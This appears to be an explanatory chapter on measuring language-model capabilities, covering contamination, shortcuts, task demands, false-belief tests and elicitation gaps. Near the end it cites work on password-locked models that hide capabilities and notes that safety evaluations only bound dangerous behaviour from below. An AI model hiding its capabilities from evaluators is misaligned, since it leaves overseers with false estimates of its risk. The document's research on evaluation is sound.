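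They then used three tests to check that the two sets matched. First, they paid people for spotting the one new problem among five. People picked it correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Next, fourteen other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Finally, two language models that predated GSM8k's publication, and so could not have seen either set, did about equally well on both.

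Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8k's. With around 1,200 items in each set and scores near 80%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but not one of 8. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's problems also tended to have bigger gaps, which suggests that they had memorized some of that text.

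The best models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Their training data may still have been contaminated, because a model that can solve any problem of this difficulty will do as well on new problems as on ones it has seen. The researchers lean toward this explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Even the contaminated models had some of the capability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The researchers tested the commercial models between April and July 2024, so their results don't cover the much stronger models that came later.

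Rewriting old problems takes less work than inventing new ones, but it can make a problem clumsier and so harder. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes a way to correct for this. An evaluator gives a model each public item and two rewritten versions with the same facts, numbers and answer, then does the same with items that have never been published. The model can't have memorized the unpublished items, so any drop on their rewritten versions must come from the rewriting. Suppose a model loses 8 points on the rewritten public items and 5 on the rewritten unpublished ones. Only the remaining 3 points could be due to contamination, and the evaluator can claim contamination only if the margins of error exclude zero. A model might still recognize a memorized problem from its numbers and recall the answer, a weakness that GSM1k avoids because its problems are new.

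Another approach is to sort a benchmark's items by how strongly a model's internal activity suggests that it has seen them, then compare its scores on the two ends of the list. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a model may do better on familiar items just because they are easier, since easy items tend to be short and formulaic, and such items are more likely to appear repeatedly online. It proposes giving every item to a panel of older or demonstrably uncontaminated models, using the share that answer it correctly as its difficulty, and then comparing the model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar items of equal difficulty.

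*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping a test set private deals with only one. Some contamination arises in the individual test run, so only whoever runs the test can report it, and the benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that scores will be free of it. None of the documents the study examined addressed all five kinds. The exact rates are uncertain because two outside coders using the same manual often disagreed with the original coding, usually about whether a question applied to a document.

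### Shortcuts

In 1904, many scientists in Germany believed that a horse named Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers with his hoof even when his trainer was absent. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk at a 2025 AI conference, and argues that AI evaluators rarely run controls like Pfungst's.

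Computer programs can also rely on shortcuts. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a 2024 essay, Mitchell describes a program that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant growths. Testing the program on new photographs from the same collection would not have revealed this. To detect the shortcut, an evaluator needs pictures of harmless moles with rulers and of cancers without them.

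An evaluator who suspects a shortcut generally needs items on which the shortcut and the capability give different answers. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 90 of the 100 items in a test. A system that uses only the shortcut scores 90%, and so does a system that has the capability but gets one item in ten wrong. The other ten items distinguish the two systems, because the first gets none of them right and the second gets about nine. But ten items are too few for a precise estimate and have little effect on the overall score, so evaluators write many more such items and report the score on them separately.

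In 2019, the linguists Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. This rule usually works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor." The researchers built a test in which this rule and two similar ones gave the right answer on half the items and the wrong answer on the other half. They tried four models that had done well on a standard test. The models were nearly always right on the first half, but scored below 10% on most kinds of item in the second half. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were consistently applying the wrong rule, not just getting confused by unusual sentences.

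Writing such items requires a guess about what the shortcut is. Mitchell's research group instead asked models to explain their answers to ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When people got the new grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models, which included OpenAI's o3. At that rate, a model that solved 80% of the puzzles would have solved only 56% of all the puzzles with the intended rule. In one case, o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but still produced the correct grid by luck, so requiring an open-ended answer doesn't entirely rule out lucky successes.

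A model's explanations are weaker evidence than its results on specially built items, because it could find the answer one way and describe another. Mitchell's group found that the stated rule almost always matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes it more likely that the models used those rules, though a model could also reach a grid by other means and then write a rule to fit it.

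### Defining a concept and using it

A model may also pass a test because the test was designed for people. A person who can define a haiku correctly can usually recognize one, so a teacher may need to ask only for the definition. A language model might reproduce the definition from its training data without being able to apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. Take all the strings of text X that are relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. People also have mistaken ones, but only in a limited set F_h. For example, a person may believe that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

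if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A good exam consists of keystone questions, which nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept can all answer correctly. But this guarantee covers only the human interpretations in F_h. A model whose interpretation lies outside that set can agree with the correct interpretation, f\*, on the whole exam and differ from it elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The results would still predict the model's score on another exam of the same kind, but not how well it uses the concept.

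To find out how common this is, the researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked seven models to define each concept, then to judge whether examples were genuine, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when the definition was right, their failure rate was 40% on producing examples, 40% on editing them, and 55%, after correction for chance, on judging them. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognized that the verse didn't rhyme.

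Some of the models also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. A high score means the model is not just applying a mistaken rule consistently, as a student with a misconception would.

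The experiment shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no human would, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. Many students can define strict dominance in game theory but get it wrong when they construct an example. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. These examples are convincing individually but don't show how often people would fail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

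The researchers made a second estimate with almost no human involvement. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The rate of disagreement between answers and grades was 0.62 on the corrected scale. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also grade its own wrong answers as correct. But the procedure counts every mistake as a failure of understanding, even a careless one in grading.

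### Practice for the test

A student who has practiced on past papers may outscore a more capable student who has never seen the format. Developers can give a model the same advantage without using any test items, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice.

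They compared 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet been through the additional training that turns them into assistants. Their formula for a model's accuracy A was

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point below which models do no better than guessing. α controls how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for models from after November 2023, when developers began to report practices that might amount to such training, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

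The researchers then gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU they trained the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8k on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, newer and older models did not differ significantly on either test. The older models had improved much more, and some of them had started at the level of guessing. On GSM8k, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

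For MMLU, the researchers have good evidence that the extra training taught the older models the format rather than the subject. When they scored the same questions without showing a list of options, the newer models' lead disappeared without any extra training. Newer models also had no lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote them as multiple-choice questions with listed options. So the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and their MMLU scores gave little reason to think that they knew more. The GSM8k result is less clear, because 600,000 worked problems could teach a model some mathematics.

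The choice of practice material is a further difficulty. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection of problems they used to prepare it. In their alternative, the model first practices on only one problem with a known answer. It then attempts each test question many times without seeing the answer key, and training rewards answers that match its own most common one. To check that this didn't just fit the model to the test, they let models practice on half the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

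They used this method to reexamine reports that special training had greatly improved the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the published results, the specially trained versions outscored the original by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished, though a version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many such gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. A skeptic could answer that their preparation is itself a form of reasoning practice, in which case the experiment shows that the original model could quickly learn to do as well, not that it already could.

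Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept that reading and use the word "potential" themselves. They prepared 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. A typical pair of benchmarks put two models in the same order about 76% of the time before preparation and about 88% afterwards. The ranking after preparation is the useful one for a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. They recommend the ordinary score if the company will use the model as it is. The method requires the ability to train the model, and the largest model in this study had 14 billion parameters.

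Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of the studies of 56 and 61 models, criticizes benchmarks more broadly. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. This worked surprisingly well for image recognition. For language models, unequal practice is one problem. Another is that when evaluators combine many tests into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones. Hardt also sees little hope in using models to grade each other. When the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction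 helps no more than doubling the number of answers that people have checked.

### When the changed items are harder

Most of these controls look for a drop in the score when the items change. The score might also drop because the new items are harder for reasons unrelated to the capability, so researchers usually test people on both versions too. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles of this kind. They then specified an alphabet in a different order, or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. If the new puzzles had simply been harder, people's scores should have fallen too.

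A human baseline doesn't fully settle the question, because some things are harder for a language model than for a person. Mitchell describes an experiment in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual string of text than when it was a common one in an equivalent task. Some evaluators therefore rate how unusual an item is separately from its other demands. Whether such mistakes count against the capability depends on the claim. Failing with an unfamiliar alphabet counts against the claim that a model can solve letter puzzles in any alphabet, even if the model can solve them in the ordinary one.

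A control can also change more than its designers intended. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climbing puppet up a hill and another push it down. Most then reached for the helper. In 2012, other psychologists noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scene, babies preferred the pusher. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new version had made it harder for babies to see that the puppet was trying to climb. In 2024, a study in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell tells this story because such exchanges are common in psychology and rare in AI, where discussion often ends after a single pair of scores.

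### A heuristic that always works

If a system's rule of thumb gives the right answer in every case, it is hard to say what the system lacks. People add long numbers by a procedure they learned at school, often without knowing why it works, and nobody denies that they can add. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces such disagreements to different ideas of what understanding is. Behaviorists consider successful behavior enough, while functionalists also require internal states that play the right roles, so in their view two systems with identical behavior could differ in whether they understand.

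The behaviorist view is usually sufficient for claims about what a system can do. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone with a rule of thumb that never failed could detect forged vases. Similarly, by the definition of potemkin understanding, a model does not have it if its interpretation agrees with f\* on every string, whatever happens inside the model. None of the controls above would expose such a system either, because its rule and the capability would give the same answer on every item.

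Knowing that a rule works in every case is difficult. Clever Hans was reliable as long as the questioner knew the answer, and for three years nobody showed that he failed otherwise. An evaluator can narrow the claim to say that a system answers a certain kind of item correctly, which may be all a user needs. If the claim covers other items, the evaluator has to test some of them or learn enough about the rule to predict where it will fail.

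## Low scores despite the capability

Almost every test item has auxiliary demands, which are requirements beyond the capability under test. In a maze test, for example, a system that can find routes may still fail because it misreads a maze drawn in text characters.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish auxiliary demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the items harder because they require more arithmetic ability. Turning the sums into stories adds a reading demand without changing the arithmetic. Without the stories, the test measures arithmetic more purely, but it isn't always easier, because familiar content sometimes helps. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a test that required speech would fail to show that infants of six to nine months already recognize the names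 of some objects.

### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

An evaluator who can see a language model's next-token probabilities can test its grammar without asking it a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If the evaluator instead asks the model which word is most likely to come next, the model has to understand the question and report its own prediction, as well as know the grammar.

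*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly, using three models from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 family. The models completed sentences, chose the more plausible of two words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), and judged grammar, first one sentence at a time and then in pairs. The probabilities nearly always gave better results than any of three kinds of prompt. Prompted judgments of grammar improved when the models saw the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences side by side. The answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task and its prompt became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

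Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir denies that this distinction applies to language models. People who stumble over a sentence can recover if they have more time, but he thinks extra time doesn't help a model, so its errors are errors of competence. But Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning first.

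Researchers can't always use a model's probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide them, and two days before a conference accepted the paper, the company restricted access to another model's probabilities. For some language tasks, prompting is the only possible method, according to *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025).

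Probabilities are not always the better measure, either. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent, as listeners often do. Cho used 60 word pairs like "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair, and six models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families. Prompting gave higher scores than probabilities for nearly all of the models, but both tests had flaws. "The movie is not excellent" has one more word than "The movie is excellent", which may lower its probability whatever the model would infer. When the prompts offered both sentences, the intended one was option 1, so a model that favored the first option would also have scored well. Hu and Levy, by contrast, used closely matched sentence pairs and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

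### Why auxiliary demands affect small models more

If a demand lowers every model's score by the same amount, the comparison between models is unaffected. Hu and Frank suspected that demands lower the scores of less capable models more, just as they affect younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each of four abilities.

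For two kinds of reasoning, the models either had to produce the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one item, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, the researchers compared prompted judgments with probabilities, as Hu and Levy had.

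Most of the gaps between methods were measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 70% is about 0.85, and so is a rise from 90% to 95.5%. The gap shrank as models got larger in three of the four areas: reasoning by analogy, word prediction and grammar. In the fourth, which included the coat problem, the trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In several of the tests, though, the gap was roughly the same for Pythia models of every size.

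The researchers also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier. When an ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain size or stage of training, smaller or less-trained models may therefore already have had it but been unable to handle the test's demands.

Hu and Frank admit that they define task demands informally. They considered a method less demanding if it resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers. But narrowing the answers does not always help. In another study they cite, models did better when they produced their own answers than when they chose from a list, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

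### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Changing the wording of a question can raise a low score without revealing a capability. One example is the false-belief test, which psychologists use to study whether children understand other people's beliefs. In the original version, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a green one. When asked where Maxi will look, none of the three-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, but 86% of the children aged six to nine did.

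Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave such stories to 17 openly available models. They used 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. In half the versions, someone moves the object while the main character is away, so the character has a false belief about where it is. In the other half, the character sees the move and has a true belief. Half of each group ended with a phrase like "John thinks the wine is in the", and half with "John goes to get the wine from the". The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two places. They counted the place to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer, so the models did not have to follow instructions or write in a fixed format.

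The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of the OLMo 2 model at the end of initial training. Each percentage is based on 48 items, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers had checked that the stories were not in the training data.

| Belief and wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
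| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The word "thinks" raises scores on the false-belief stories, from 4% to 56% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 94% for the next larger one. But it lowers scores on the true-belief stories, which rules out the explanation that the word removes an obstacle. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model names the object's old location almost nine times in ten, whether or not the character saw the move. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always names the new location with "goes to get". Neither pattern shows that the model tracks what the character knows. The largest model comes closest to doing so with "goes to get", getting 79% of the stories right across both kinds.

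The researchers propose that models learn to expect a contrast with the facts after "Alex thinks" because people often say this when Alex may be wrong. To test this, they measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings, then added that difference while the model processed other stories. At the layers where this worked best, it raised accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes to get" and lowered it on the matching true-belief ones. This is good evidence that the verb itself affects the answer, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may still do some social reasoning that the verb interferes with.

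They argue that a model should be credited with understanding beliefs only if it does equally well on true and false ones. Even people don't quite meet this standard. In earlier research with these stories, people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly and found the true-belief ones somewhat harder. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Judged against actual human performance, a small difference between the two kinds of story would be normal, so the models' problem is the size of the difference.

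### Matching the conditions for people and machines

Comparisons with people raise the same problem, since an auxiliary demand may affect only one side. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for each side's constraints, and describes three ways to do this, one of which is to give machines human limits. For example, engineers can fool image classifiers with changes to a picture too small for people to see, which seemed to show that machines process images very differently from people. But human eyes blur fine detail before the brain processes it. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the classifiers, a picture of a cat altered so that the classifiers labeled it a dog also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

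Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, call a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". No person would do this unprompted, but people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

The third way is to adapt the task separately to people and to machines. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly when the piece is below a certain size. The accuracy of machines fell gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When the pieces were chosen to suit machines, the machines' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

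Matched conditions can also make a low score more convincing. Firestone cites nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but stayed near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision and a restricted set of answers could not explain the gap between the two tasks. Firestone took this as a deep difference between people and such networks, but its cause is uncertain. One proposal was that visual reasoning needs feedback connections, which these networks lack. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) argues that feedback may not be necessary.

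A language model's score can depend heavily on whether it is given instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a dispute about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", which comes several words earlier. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled the hardest of these sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

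Lampinen's result changes the conclusion about what the models could do, but does not settle how well they would do without examples. It also raises the question of how much help for a model is equivalent to a person's training. Some linguists object to a different adjustment, in which evaluators measure a model's probabilities but ask people for judgments. They think models and people should do the same task.

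### The argument from anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf use such cases in a general argument:

1. Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions.
2. Competence and performance can come apart in either direction. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may perform badly.
3. Language models, like students, are subject to factors that lower their performance without being part of the competence under test.
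4. A failure is therefore evidence of missing competence only to the extent that the evaluator has ruled out such factors.
5. Researchers allow for these factors in people but often ignore them in language models, without any good reason for the difference. This is a bias in favor of humans.

Most of the evidence concerns the third premise. Besides auxiliary demands, Millière and Rathkopf point to limits on computation, such as having to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and to interference inside a model. In one example of interference, researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier kept causing errors until further training removed them.

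One could say that such a network simply has a fragile competence. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method and show that it works. Both descriptions are accurate. A user of the network gets wrong answers either way, but someone who wants to know what a little more training might bring out needs to know about the hidden method.

The fifth premise is the weakest, at least in the strong form that Millière and Rathkopf give it. They say that researchers who study language models infer missing competence from bad performance, but don't infer competence from good performance. Plenty of people do infer capabilities from high benchmark scores. The narrower claim that a failure needs as much scrutiny as a success still holds.

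Millière and Rathkopf warn against a second bias, the assumption that a system is incompetent if it solves a problem differently from people, even when its method always works.

The opposite danger is excusing every failure. Millière and Rathkopf define fair conditions as those in which auxiliary factors don't interfere, so someone determined to defend the claim that a model has a capability could call the conditions unfair after any failure. To prevent this, the defender has to name the interfering factor and predict how the model will perform without it.

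Lewis and Mitchell took language models' low scores on letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles also require counting places in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. If Webb and colleagues are right, a model should also struggle to say which letter comes two places after k in the new alphabet, even though that involves no analogy. It should do much better at the puzzles with a tool that counts. If it counts well and still fails the puzzles, poor counting doesn't explain the failure.

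### Ten additions in one item

Evaluators can also lower a score by combining several tasks into one item. Suppose a system gets 95% of additions right. An evaluator puts ten of them in each item and gives credit only if all ten answers are correct. If the errors are independent, the expected score is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A system that gets 95% of individual additions right would score about 60% on items that each require ten correct additions, even though no single addition is harder. With 50 additions per item, it would score about 8%. A reader who saw only the lower scores might conclude that the system is bad at arithmetic. To score 90% on items with ten additions, a system would need to get about 99% of individual additions right.

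If the errors cluster, for example because the system understands some items and misreads others completely, the score falls less. The evaluator can check for clustering by marking each addition separately.

Whether combining several sums into one item hides the capability depends on the claim. A claim about how large the numbers can be should not depend on how many sums each item contains. But for an accountant who needs a whole column to be correct, 60% is the right figure.

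### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested language models on puzzles that they could enlarge to require many more steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river. The researchers compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3.

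The researchers found three ranges of complexity. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the reasoning models only delay the collapse and have the same fundamental limitations as the others.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, rejects that conclusion. It argues that the tests didn't separate the ability to reason from limits on how much a model can write. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. At ten tokens per move, a plausible assumption, listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens. A model that could write at most 64,000 tokens would have room for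 12 disks but not 13. That limit could explain failures at 13 or more disks, but not a collapse at a smaller size.

Accumulated slips could provide one. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and can't recover from a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% per move | Chance at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
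| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse from a system that is equally good at every move. A defender of the Apple study could answer that a good reasoner would notice and correct its mistakes, and that carrying out a long procedure reliably is part of what the puzzles measure. If so, the claim should be about reliability over long procedures, because the collapse alone does not show that a model can't work out what to do.

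The comment also warns that automatic grading can overlook puzzles that have no solution. For example, in one classic river-crossing puzzle, six couples cannot get across in a boat that holds three. A model that recognized that a puzzle was impossible would fail if the grader accepted only a list of moves. This objection applies only to the impossible puzzles, so it can't explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

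A further objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but a simple rule gives every move. A river-crossing puzzle may take few moves but require searching through many wrong ones. The comment recommends accepting solutions in several forms. For example, a model could write a short program that prints all 32,767 moves. The model would not have to write out each move itself, but it might reproduce a program from its training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. An evaluator could change the rules so that the familiar program no longer works.

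The collapse is good evidence that the models tested could not produce long, flawless lists of moves under the study's conditions, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. The study also dates from mid-2025, so the problem sizes at which its models failed don't indicate where later models would fail.

### When a failure counts against the capability

The most direct control is a matched task, which has the same auxiliary demands but doesn't require the capability being tested. For the 15-disk puzzle, an evaluator could give the model the complete list of moves and ask it to copy the list. If the model can't copy a list of that length, its failure to produce one is not evidence about its planning ability. For mazes, the evaluator could draw the correct route and ask the model to write it down in the required form.

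The result of a matched task can also be used to roughly correct a score. Suppose a model solves 45% of the mazes in a test and correctly writes down 50% of the routes it is shown. If failures to find a route and failures to write it down are independent, and lucky guesses are rare, the model finds the route in about 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%, of the mazes, and most of its failures come from writing the route down. If it had correctly written down 95% of the routes it was shown, the same score would imply that it finds the route in only about 47% of the mazes.

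A matched task can also reveal undeserved successes, as the true-belief stories did. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes false-belief items with a second question that checks whether the model understood the task. The second question is there partly because a model could pass a false-belief test by assuming the character is always wrong.

Using several answer formats helps if they make different demands on the model. For the Tower of Hanoi, three wordings of a prompt that all require a full list of moves share the same obstacle. A better set would include the full list, the next move from a position halfway through, and a choice between two possible moves. Each format needs its own baseline for guessing. If the model does well only on the last format, the evaluator should check that it isn't using a shortcut, such as always moving the smallest disk.

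The errors can show what went wrong. A list of moves that is correct until it reaches the output limit suggests a different problem from one with an illegal move near the beginning. In the arithmetic test, a model that often forgets to carry has a problem with addition, while one that writes "fifty-seven" where the grader expects "57" has only used the wrong format. An evaluator can also vary the complexity of the maze and the length of the route separately. If accuracy falls when mazes become more complicated but routes stay the same length, the cause is probably the maze. If it falls when routes become longer in equally simple mazes, the cause may be the writing or the number of steps.

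An evaluator can justifiably conclude that a system lacks a capability if it passes a matched task, which has the same auxiliary demands but doesn't require the capability, and still fails the target task in several formats that don't share an obstacle. The system should also make more errors on items that require more of the capability. Suppose a model copies routes almost perfectly and solves small mazes, whether it has to choose the next step or write out the full route. In large mazes, it chooses the next step no better than chance and fails to write out the full route. An evaluator can then reasonably say that the model lacks the capability to solve large mazes under the conditions tested, although a better prompt or more computation might still change the result.

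## Elicitation, and claims that a capability is absent

A model that fails a test might pass it with a better prompt, more time or a little training. Elicitation is trying to get a model's best performance by such means. The elicitation gap is the difference between the observed performance and the best that reasonable elicitation would reach. Suppose a model solves 30% of mazes when it must answer at once, but would solve 70% if it could write notes first. The gap is 40 percentage points, but an evaluator who never lets the model write notes sees only the 30%.

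In symbols, let S(c) be the model's expected score under conditions c, and let C be the set of all reasonable conditions. If c₀ stands for the conditions of the actual test, then

elicitation gap = (maximum of S(c) over all c in C) − S(c₀)

If a test is run under reasonable conditions, the system's score can't be higher than the best score it could get across all reasonable conditions. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do.

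The bound fails if the successes didn't come from the capability, for example because the model had memorized the answers. It can also fail through luck, when an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best result. If fifty prompts all have a true success rate of 50% on a 200-item test, and their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 58%. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring the score on another.

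In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), the word "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single words from French may tell it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that the worst dangerous behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate it.

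### What evaluators can change

Prompting requires fewer resources than other elicitation methods, but its effects are hard to predict. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which evaluators would have been unlikely to think of testing in advance.

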